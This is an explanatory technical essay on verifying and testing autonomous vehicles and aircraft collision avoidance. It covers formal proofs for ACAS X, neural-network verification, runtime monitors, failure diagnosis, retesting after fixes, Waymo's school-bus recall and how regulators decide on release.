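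In one case from the first test, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. If neither pilot changes anything, the climbing aircraft passes 560 feet above the other. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft climbs just 68 feet more, while the other descends to 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting altitude, so they pass 32 feet apart. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it. In a similar case from the 2015 study, the main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet.

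The theorem is fully proved for the model, but the comparison with the table is weaker evidence. ACAS X interpolates between table entries in flight, and Jeannin and colleagues checked only the entries. They call this "a (thorough) test of the ACAS X logic tables, but not a verification". They also left out sensor errors, the extra costs that ACAS X adds in flight, and encounters with several aircraft or with another aircraft that has its own collision avoidance system.

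*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It models the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions, and proves conditions under which one pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The proof still depends on a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy works against a more agile aircraft that flies in the worst possible way.

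Such proofs take skilled people a long time. The Future of Life Institute's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, a summary of a grant to Platzer, says the ACAS X analysis succeeded, "albeit with non-negligible effort".

### Checking the neural networks

The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, take up a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. Because a network can differ from the table it replaces, it needs its own safety analysis.

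These networks consist mostly of *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing on their input, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that do and don't pass on their input. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an algorithm that considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. They used it to check properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each.

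Many later tools first calculate rough bounds and then split the problem where the bounds are too loose. Suppose a small network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a rough upper bound on the output is 2. Splitting the range at zero shows that only one term can be positive at a time, which lowers the bound to the true maximum of 1. A large network may need a huge number of splits.

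Checking the network alone covers only one decision at a time. A tool might prove that a driving network always brakes when an obstacle is less than 40 metres away, but at 25 m/s the car needs 57 metres to stop, so it can satisfy this property and still crash. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran reported that an early set of ACAS Xu networks was unsafe when they analysed the closed loop.

Teuber and colleagues connected the two kinds of proof. The ACAS X theorem covers every controller that chooses only permitted advisories, so they used a network verifier to search the invariant set for any state in which the network's advisory isn't permitted. If there is none, the theorem also applies to the network, for encounters of any length.

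They tested this on eight research networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLU units each. The other aircraft was in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible NMAC. Two networks were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples once the other aircraft could climb or descend. The proofs also ignored decisions to issue no advisory, as the original theorem had done.

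The same study shows that good average performance can hide safety problems. A network trained to steer an airship in wind performed very well in ordinary tests, but the verifier found that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The size of network that engineers can verify depends on what they are trying to prove. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues put the frontier at 270 units for properties that cover a network's whole input space. Tools that check only a small region around one input could sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A result on one such benchmark gives little information about a closed loop, where a verifier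 has to follow the network through many decisions.

Cameras make safety harder to prove because the proof needs a model of every image the camera might produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small neural network that generates an image from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. Each condition can vary within an interval and change at every time step. A proof covers every combination of conditions in those intervals.

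Akinwande and colleagues tested their procedure on emergency braking. They divided the starting states into cells and first looked for crashes by random sampling. For the remaining cells, they calculated reachable sets forwards, split cells where the bounds were too loose, analysed several steps together, and finally worked backwards from the failures. On a greyscale version with an older image generator, they resolved every cell, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, they resolved over 80% with their new generator.

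"Resolved" means that the procedure either proved a cell safe or found a crash in it, so the percentages measure how much the verifier could decide, not how safe the car is. The proofs also apply to images from a generator that learned from simulated camera images, although it reproduced unseen images more accurately than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. A proof for a range of lighting doesn't account for other changes to the image, such as those caused by mud on the lens.

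A safety proof can be partly statistical when an exact bound can't be obtained. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine reachable sets and an image generator with sampling bounds that hold for any distribution. They also train controllers to do well under this combined test and try them on simulated aircraft landings, simulated lane following and a miniature car on a physical track.

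### Monitors, fallbacks and filters

The assumptions behind a proof can stop being true during a drive, so the vehicle needs to check them as it goes. A *runtime monitor* compares the current state with a safety condition and triggers a response when the condition is about to break. In the braking example, suppose fog cuts the sensor range to 30 metres. The monitor has to find the highest speed at which the car can stop within that distance:

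0.5v + v²/14 = 30, so v ≈ 17.3 m/s

On a wet road with b = 5 m/s², the limit is 15 m/s. If the range drops suddenly while the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car needs about 0.9 seconds to react and brake to 17.3 m/s. The car may be unable to avoid an obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead during that time. If fog thickens gradually, the monitor can lower the speed limit in time.

The *Simplex* arrangement combines a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback that engineers can prove safe. A monitor lets the complex controller drive only while the fallback could still take over successfully, so engineers don't have to verify the network itself. The monitor must switch early enough to allow for the delay between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks, which raises the gap at which the monitor must switch from 38.6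 metres to 40.6.

A *safety filter* makes smaller corrections. It takes the action the main controller has chosen and changes it only as much as needed to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where h is a barrier function and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer. For the braking car, we can use h = d − 0.5v − v²/(2b) and treat the half-second as a safety margin for a filter that acts immediately. The highest acceleration the filter allows is then

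(αh − v) / (0.5 + v/b)

| Gap at 20 m/s, with b = 7 m/s² | Highest acceleration, α = 1 per second | Highest acceleration, α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.4 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² |
| 50 m | −2.6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 45 m | −4.0 m/s² | −2.1 m/s² |
| 38.6 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

With the smaller α, the filter brakes earlier and more gently. With the larger one, it leaves the driving software alone for longer.

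Engineers can derive a monitor directly from a proof with ModelPlex, a tool that turns a proved model into a formula for checking which actions are safe in the current state. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues build a whole controller from safety proofs in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. The controller selects and combines action sequences from a fixed collection, and it stays safe indefinitely if the model's assumptions hold.

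Jeannin and colleagues suggested three ways to use their safe regions in ACAS X. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories very heavily when they optimise the table, or apply that penalty in flight, when the system already makes similar adjustments. The third option is a monitor that checks the final advisory and replaces it if necessary. The monitor gives the strongest guarantee when the model's assumptions hold, but it adds another component to the system. It would also overrule some good advisories, because the safe regions allow for pilots who respond unusually badly.

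### When the monitor causes the danger

Cautious assumptions lead to false alarms. Suppose a monitor on the braking car always assumes a wet road and starts an emergency procedure whenever the car first detects an obstacle at less than 50 metres. Such late detections occur in 2.3% of approaches. On a dry road, the car would have hit the obstacle in only 9 approaches in a million, so the monitor raises about 2,500 alarms for every collision that would have occurred. Measuring the grip of the road would avoid most of these alarms, but the monitor would then depend on that measurement.

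False alarms matter more if the fallback is dangerous. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars can brake at up to 7 m/s². To avoid being hit from behind, the front car must brake no harder than 4.6 m/s². But if it has detected an obstacle 45 metres ahead, it must brake at 5.7 m/s² or more to stop in time. No constant braking rate avoids both collisions. In a proof that covers only the obstacle, a full emergency stop would still count as safe.

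The designer needs to include the car behind in the model and make the automated car act earlier, for example by slowing gently when someone follows too closely. This makes the state larger and the proof harder. Stopping is also only a temporary solution, because a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle to other traffic.

A monitor can therefore make the car less safe overall. Suppose one prevents 99% of the 9 collisions per million approaches, but causes an unnecessary emergency stop in 2% of approaches. If one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end crash, the monitor prevents about 9 collisions per million approaches and causes 20. It reduces total collisions only if fewer than about one in 2,250 unnecessary stops ends in a crash. The crashes may also differ in severity, which an approver would have to consider. Testers need to simulate the vehicle with its monitor and fallback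 switched on, because tests of the main controller alone can't reveal the crashes they cause.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that detecting a problem doesn't determine the right response. In the paper's example, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes are weakening. The vehicle could then brake earlier in future, stop altogether, or keep driving only in less hazardous conditions. The paper describes both identifying the right fallback and verifying it as difficult.

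A monitor can also fail together with the system it monitors. The braking car's perception software, for example, ignores any object first detected beyond 80 metres. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same software, those objects are missing from the list, so the monitor calculates that the road is clear and never intervenes. A proof that the monitor always responds correctly to its input would still be valid, because the error is in the input.

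A separate sensor helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first, as with the redundant software that Butler and Finelli discussed. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions where the radar also misses the obstacle, the two together miss about one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their misses were independent.

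Monitors can also check a system against physical evidence. If the software requests braking at 7 m/s² and the car slows at only 5 m/s², the brakes or the road must be worse than the model assumes, whatever the camera shows. The monitor can then reduce the speed limit for the rest of the drive. But it can detect the problem only when the car brakes hard, which may not happen until an emergency.

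## Diagnose failures, correct the system and test it again

A search for failures can produce thousands of failing runs, many of which repeat the same fault with slightly different noise. Before changing the software, engineers group similar runs, work out what each group has in common, and estimate each group's share of the total failure probability.

Counting the runs in each group is a poor way to estimate that share. Suppose a search on the braking car returns 990 collisions after late detections and 10 after detections beyond 80 metres, which the perception software misclassifies as reflections. Late detection causes 99% of the collisions found, but only 9 of the 41 failures per million under the disturbance model, or 22%, so fixing the reflection fault would prevent more collisions.

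### Three noise patterns from 300 collisions

Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to analyse 300 simulated collisions of their commercial trucking software. PCA finds a few patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every run in a set. They represented each run as a list of errors in the truck's perceived position of the vehicle cutting in, with one error along the road and one across it at every time step.

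In a toy example, three collisions have errors of (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6) metres over three successive readings. The average is (0, 2, 4), and the runs differ from it by −1, 0 and +1 times the pattern (0, 1, 2). One number per run can therefore replace three. For real data, the runs form the rows of a matrix D. After subtracting the average run μ, PCA factorises the matrix as

D = UΣVᵀ

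The columns of V are the patterns, or *principal components*, in order of how much of the variation between runs they capture. Keeping only the first k columns, V_k, reduces each run to k numbers, and a second formula turns those numbers back into noise:

D* = DV_k

D̂ = D*V_kᵀ + μ

Between these two steps, Warner and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters around a chosen number of centres. They found three clusters and converted each into a typical noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences in the original scenario and in similar ones, the truck crashed every time. A developer can therefore start with three repeatable tests instead of 300 separate runs. The largest entries in the components came just before the collisions, which suggests that position errors do the most harm at that point.

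The errors across the road followed much the same pattern in every collision, while those along the road varied more and included some outlying groups. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road have more influence on the outcome, but the variation alone doesn't show this. An error that must take a particular value to cause a crash will hardly vary between crashes, while an irrelevant one can vary freely. The noise model also allows much larger errors along the road. A better test would be to remove one type of error from the failing runs and simulate them again.

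The three patterns also leave out a lot, because the first three components capture only 40% of the variance in the errors along the road. All 300 collisions came from one network trained by adaptive stress testing, whose failures were less plausible and less varied than those from diffusion sampling, so some of the patterns may be artifacts of the search method. Warner and colleagues found one such artifact, in which the network first shifted the other vehicle to the right, which served no purpose because the noise has to shift it to the left to cause a collision. They say the same analysis would work on diffusion-sampled failures, though their evaluation of that method produced only nine collisions, too few to cluster reliably.

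The patterns show which perception errors the planner can't tolerate. They don't identify a fault in the planner's code. Warner and colleagues present them as a way to trace failures to flaws in perception, but the simulator added the errors itself, so engineers still need to check whether real sensors make such errors.

### Explaining a failure in words

A noise pattern shows which inputs lead to a crash, but not how the software handled them. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, examine the neural network that drives the car and use a second model to describe its failures in words. For each camera frame, their program calculates a warning score

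ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂U + λ₃Δ

where the three λs are weights. Γ is the share of the network's visual evidence that lies outside relevant areas, such as lanes and nearby vehicles. U measures how much its commands vary when it processes the same frame several times with small random changes. Δ is the change in its commands since the previous frame.

The program joins high-scoring frames into short sequences and passes them to a vision-language model, which can process images and text. The model labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and writes an explanation covering the type and severity of the failure, the visual evidence and the other road users involved. In one failure that Do and colleagues describe, the network was uncertain which way to steer around an oncoming car. It steered slightly left in each frame, but never far enough to avoid the car.

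An engineer can act on an explanation like this more easily than on a table of noise, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong. Do and colleagues tested the visual evidence on a sequence of 13 frames. Hiding the image regions that their program marked as important changed the steering, while hiding the same number of random patches had almost no effect. The result supports the choice of regions in that sequence, but it doesn't test the written diagnosis.

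The next stage of their method provides a partial test. A language model turns each diagnosis into new scenarios that should trigger the same weakness, and the program rejects any in which the intended failure doesn't occur. It also rejects scenarios that break the laws of physics or make a collision unavoidable.

### What to do about a known cause

Once engineers know why a system fails, they can change the design, retrain the software, narrow the operational design domain or accept the risk. In an earlier version of the braking example, heavy rain fell in 1 approach in 100 and cut the average detection distance to 45 metres. The car failed in about 1,000 of every million approaches.

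One design change is to slow the car to 15 m/s in heavy rain. It then needs only 23.6 metres to stop, and its failure probability in heavy rain drops to 9 in a million, the same as in dry weather. However, the car has to detect the rain, and if it misses heavy rain one time in ten, it still fails about 109 times in a million overall.

Retraining the perception software on images taken in rain might let the car detect obstacles earlier without slowing down. The developer can't know how much this will help until they test the new version, and retraining may also change how the car behaves in dry weather.

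Keeping the car off the road in heavy rain narrows its operational design domain and excludes 1% of approaches, but the car still needs a safe response to rain that starts during a journey. Remedies can also be operational. A report filed with NHTSA for a 2026 recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles distinguishes affected from unaffected systems by "operational changes" made on 20 April.

Accepting the risk of a rare failure is reasonable when preventing it would do more harm than the failure itself. For example, ACAS X would need extra alerts to guard against sudden last-second manoeuvres, and those alerts might cause more harm than they prevent.

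### Training on the failures

Retraining is attractive because a search for failures also produces training data. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between searching for failures and retraining the driving policy. Its scene generator, a diffusion model of traffic, identifies the few vehicles most likely to come into conflict with others and steers them towards a collision, with a penalty for moving unlike recorded traffic. After each round, the policy trains on the resulting scenes, and the generator then creates scenes to test the updated policy, which become more aggressive as the policy improves.

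On the scenes used to tune the method, retraining the policy eliminated collisions under moderate attack and reduced them by 43% under stronger attack. On unseen scenes from the same data set, it reduced collisions by 30% to 37.5%. The results on unseen scenes are the better estimate of what the policy learned, because Guo and colleagues chose the training settings to suit the tuning scenes.

The effect on ordinary driving is unknown, because the other traffic was trying to cause a collision in all these tests. Average acceleration rose by 27% on the tuning scenes under moderate attack and fell by 98% and 131% on the unseen ones. Guo and colleagues interpret the fall as more cautious driving in unfamiliar situations. A fall of 131% is possible only if average acceleration can be negative, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the car avoids collisions by hardly moving, it is safer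 but less useful.

Do and colleagues report larger gains. They retrained four driving networks on scenarios from their own method and from two others, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which use language models to generate scenarios without diagnosing the network. The table gives the average share of test scenarios that each network completed without an infraction:

| Driving network | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
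|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The test scenarios came from the same three generators as the training scenarios, so each retrained network faced some tests similar to its training data, an advantage the original networks lacked. The comparison suggests that diagnosis helps, but it doesn't show that the retrained networks would complete around 90% of dangerous situations from another source.

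Too many failures in the training data can also make a policy overcautious. Suppose 1 in 1,000 blurred shapes on the road is a real obstacle, but half of those in the training set are. A network that learns the training frequencies overstates the odds of an obstacle by a factor of about a thousand. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the network estimates about 9%, and a car with a braking threshold of 1% brakes hard. Developers can reduce this effect by mixing in ordinary driving, as Do and colleagues did, or by giving the failures less weight. They should still compare how often the car brakes unnecessarily in normal traffic before and after retraining.

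### Why a corrected system needs fresh tests

Suppose the braking software has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a collision in 1 of every 10 million approaches. Together they cause 100 collisions per million approaches. A tester runs 100,000 random approaches and sees about ten collisions, and the engineers fix the ten faults responsible. The software now fails 99 times per million approaches instead of 100. But if the tester repeats the same 100,000 approaches, the software passes them all, and the 3/n bound appears to show a failure probability below 30 in a million. In a fresh set of 100,000 random approaches, the software would still have about ten collisions.

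The bound assumes that nobody used the test runs to improve the software. Once engineers have used a set of failures to correct the software, those runs can show whether the known faults remain, but they are no longer a random sample of what the software will face.

Even with fresh tests for every version, a team that keeps trying until one passes may accept a version that misses the safety target. A version that just misses the target has almost a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the team tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, which raises the 3 in the 3/n bound to 6 and doubles the number of failure-free runs each version needs.

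Replaying an old failure can also be misleading because the disturbances that caused the crash were timed to the old software's decisions. If the new version brakes half a second earlier, the same disturbances may arrive too late to cause a crash even though the fault is still there. Testers should therefore also restart the search near the old failure to look for new disturbances.

A fix can also cause new failures. For example, the braking car's rule to ignore objects first detected beyond 80 metres might have started as a fix for false alarms caused by reflections. With this rule, the car would pass every test with a reflection but have 32 more collisions per million approaches with real obstacles.

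### Searching for cases where only one version fails

*Differential stress testing* looks for new failures by comparing two systems directly. Lee and colleagues run a simulator for each system in parallel, using the same random seeds. A tree search then maximises the difference between the two outcomes to find likely runs in which the system under test fails but the other, the *baseline*, does not.

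Suppose the braking car's new program detects obstacles 2 metres farther away on average but reacts more slowly, so the car needs 42.6 metres to stop instead of 38.6. On a draw four standard deviations below the mean, the old version detects the obstacle at 40 metres and the car stops in time, while the new version detects it at 42 metres and the car hits it. A differential search would return this case. It would find no case where only the old version fails, because the new version fails on every draw that makes the old one fail.

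Testers can also generate random runs with one system and replay them with the other, but this is even less efficient than an ordinary random search for failures, because a useful run must be one of the rare ones in which the first system fails and the second does not.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in both directions, looking for near mid-air collisions (NMACs):

| Search for an NMAC with | While this system avoids one | Failing paths, out of 27,000 | Starting encounters with a failing path |
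|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The result favours ACAS X, but less strongly than it might appear. Paths from the same starting encounter can be very similar, so it is better to compare encounters, 22 against 10. Even if these were 32 independent random cases, two equally safe systems would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. As with other searches, the counts are not failure rates. The search is mainly useful for giving developers 28 specific paths on which ACAS X did worse than the old system.

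The comparison works only if the shared seeds produce the same disturbances in both simulators. If one version uses an extra random number, all later disturbances may change, and the search will then compare two unrelated encounters. A differential search also misses any failure that both systems share, so an updated system still needs an ordinary search and a new estimate of its failure rate.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

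American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA opened its first investigation into the problem on 17 October. In one incident in the file, a car with no safety operator stopped and then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off.

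In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. An existing feature kept the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on. According to Waymo, this behaviour did not occur before the release. Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July, but the fault could not have appeared in that driving because it was introduced in August.

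Waymo noticed the first known case, from 22 September, while monitoring its cars on the road. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in such events and developed a correction. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation" that the report doesn't describe. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

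The violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. It also reports Waymo's view that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo from NHTSA official Topka (2025), the district had already asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Stopping at those times would have narrowed the operational design domain while the cause remained uncertain.

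Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin at those times on 12 January 2026, when one passed a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a different sequence from the one in the recall report. The car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The investigator has not yet determined the probable cause. This failure could not occur in a test where remote assistants always answer correctly, so a complete test has to include their mistakes.

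In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

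That majority shows that violations continued, but not whether they became less frequent. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and nearly a year between the update and the query. If 40 of 100 incidents had occurred in the first period and 60 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to about 1.2. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. To judge the fix, the agency needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many of the later violations had the same cause as the earlier ones.

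## Decide whether to release the system, and revise the decision from its record

An approver has to choose between releasing a system, restricting it and asking for more tests, usually without knowing its true failure rate. Suppose the tests so far leave two possibilities for the braking car. Its detection distance has a standard deviation of either 5 metres or 6, and the approver finds both equally credible. The car then fails in either 9 or 178 of every million approaches, and the expected failure probability is

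0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 178 ≈ 93 in a million

About 95% of this comes from the worse case. More simulation can't show which case is correct, because the simulator will keep returning 9 in a million when set to 5 metres and 178 in a million when set to 6 metres.

The approver could release the car at its normal 20 m/s or restrict it to 18. The restriction adds 56 seconds of travel per obstacle and cuts the failure probability to less than 2 in a million in either case. If the approver considers a collision as bad as 30 days of lost travelling time, the average losses per obstacle, in seconds, are:

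| | Standard deviation 5 m | Standard deviation 6 m | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 20 m/s | 24 | 460 | 242 |
| Restrict to 18 m/s | 56 | 60 | 58 |

The restriction is the better choice for now. But if the approver learned that the standard deviation was 5 metres, releasing the car at full speed would save 32 seconds per obstacle. The chance that it is 5 metres is one half, so learning the standard deviation would save 16 seconds per obstacle on average. Decision theorists call this average saving the *value of information*.

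Measuring detection distances on real roads can supply the answer. Each measurement multiplies the odds between the two cases by the ratio of their probability densities at that distance. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the true case grows, on average, by this much per measurement:

ln(6/5) + 5²/(2 × 6²) − 1/2 ≈ 0.0295 if the true standard deviation is 5 metres

ln(5/6) + 6²/(2 × 5²) − 1/2 ≈ 0.0377 if it is 6 metres

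For odds of 100 to 1, the total must reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6. That takes an average of about 156 measurements if the answer is 5 metres and 122 if it is 6. About one in six sets of 156 measurements would give odds below 7 to 1, and the tester would have to keep measuring. At five minutes each, 156 measurements take 13 hours, which is worthwhile if the car will meet more than about 3,000 obstacles. Odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 5 metres would lower the expected failure probability from 93 in a million to about 11 in a million.

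All of this assumes that detection distances follow a normal distribution far beyond the measured range. The shortest of 156 distances would typically be about 47 metres, and the car crashes only below 38.6 metres, so the measurements provide no direct evidence about crashes. Without the normal distribution, 156 approaches with no crash support only the 3/n bound, which puts the failure probability below 2%. Suppose the approver also thinks there is a 1% chance that some hidden condition occurs once in 1,000 approaches and always causes a collision. If the condition exists, there is an 86% chance that it would appear in none of the 156 approaches. Even if it didn't appear, the possibility that it exists would add about 9 in a million to the expected failure probability, nearly doubling it.

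Information is also worth nothing if it can't change the decision. The speed restriction is better in both cases if a collision is worse than about ten weeks of delay, and full speed is better in both if a collision is less bad than about four days of delay. Most people would consider a collision that injures someone much worse than ten weeks of delay, so they could impose the lower speed without measuring anything.

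### Four standards for "safe enough"

Regulators usually compare the vehicle with a standard and rarely assign a monetary value to a collision. A car that meets one standard can fail another.

Most public comparisons, including Waymo's, use the average human driver as their benchmark. A fleet that meets this standard won't increase crashes if it replaces average driving. But the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the car could still be more dangerous than the sober person who would otherwise have driven. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, wants self-driving vehicles "held to a higher standard", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

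A careful driver is a stricter comparison. UN Regulation No. 157 uses one, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. The result depends on when the comparison starts. Waymo's claim may be true of the last second or two, but a careful driver might have passed the school at less than 17 mph.

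Another standard is that the vehicle should cause no new kinds of harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes some that human drivers seldom cause. In Wuhan, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. In the United States, Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered sprains and whiplash when their cars stopped suddenly, often for debris that wasn't there. This standard would block every release if applied strictly, since any new system will fail in some new way. It works better as a reason to examine certain failures more closely, as the ACAS X developers did with the near mid-air collisions that their system induced.

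An absolute rate requires no comparison with human drivers. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is just over a third of the American rate, which is about 2.75 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at an average of 25 mph. To demonstrate the EU target from driving data alone, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death.

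### Release early or wait

The argument for early release is that waiting also causes deaths if the new cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. Human drivers would cause about 121 deaths over that distance at the 2025 rate. Cars that were 20% safer would save 24 of those lives while producing the evidence, and cars that were 20% worse would cause 24 more deaths. On these numbers, release saves lives on average as soon as the improvement is more likely than the decline, long before anyone has proved it.

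Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana holds a version of this view. She said in 2025 that driverless taxis are "not perfection" but are safer than human drivers, and that society would accept a death caused by one if companies are transparent about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In the same article, California state senator Dave Cortese says Waymo is "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding as quickly as it can with as little local control as possible.

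Cortese's objection holds whatever the average, because the 24 people saved and the 24 killed would be different people, and pedestrians and road workers never agreed to the bet. A practical objection is that the developer knows most about the odds and also gains most from a release.

Both arguments leave out the option of stopping. A fleet that starts small can stop long before 11 billion miles if its record looks bad. Waymo started small when it opened its freeway service in November 2025, offering it at first only to some riders in three areas, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. A staged release limits the harm only if someone watches the right events and acts on them.

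### What goes into a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for building and assessing safety cases for autonomous products. It requires the developer to state each claim, support it, and keep checking it after release, but it doesn't prescribe a crash rate or a number of test miles.

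A short safety case for the braking car might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The car always stops within 38.6 metres from 20 m/s | A proof, plus track tests of the brakes and the reaction time | A wet road |
| Detection distances follow the disturbance model | Measurements on real roads | A cluster of short detections |
| The car fails about 11 times in a million under that model | Simulation | An error in either claim above |
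| No important condition is missing | Road experience and incident reports | A new kind of incident |

If the approver is 95% sure of each of the four claims and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 81%. Ten million more simulated approaches would barely change that, because simulation directly supports only the third claim.

Some rules limit the use of simulation as evidence. UN Regulation No. 157 lets manufacturers use it for situations that are hard to stage physically, but they must show that the simulator's results agree with physical tests. The EU regulation also requires an assessment of whether the simulation tools are credible. SORA, the risk assessment method European regulators use for drones, allows simulation as evidence alongside testing, analysis and operating experience. American federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles,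 so no federal official decides before release whether a simulation is good enough. The regulator can investigate and press for a recall afterwards.

### A driving test by outsiders

Developers write their own safety cases, which makes independent tests valuable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that no systematic programme of such tests exists, and they propose a two-part programme that doesn't require access to the vehicle's software.

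Like a driving licence test, the Behavioral Competency Test puts the vehicle in set situations, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of difficulty. The level depends on how hard the vehicle must brake compared with recorded human drivers, and the vehicle fails a competency if it collides even once. The Driving Intelligence Test places the vehicle in simulated city traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling. At each critical moment, the test changes only the behaviour of the road user most likely to collide with the vehicle.

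*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. The program passed 6 of 14 competencies. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and failed unprotected left turns because it collided in under 3% of runs. Where it passed, it was often too cautious, over-reacting to 81% of the cars that cut in. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, around 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles.

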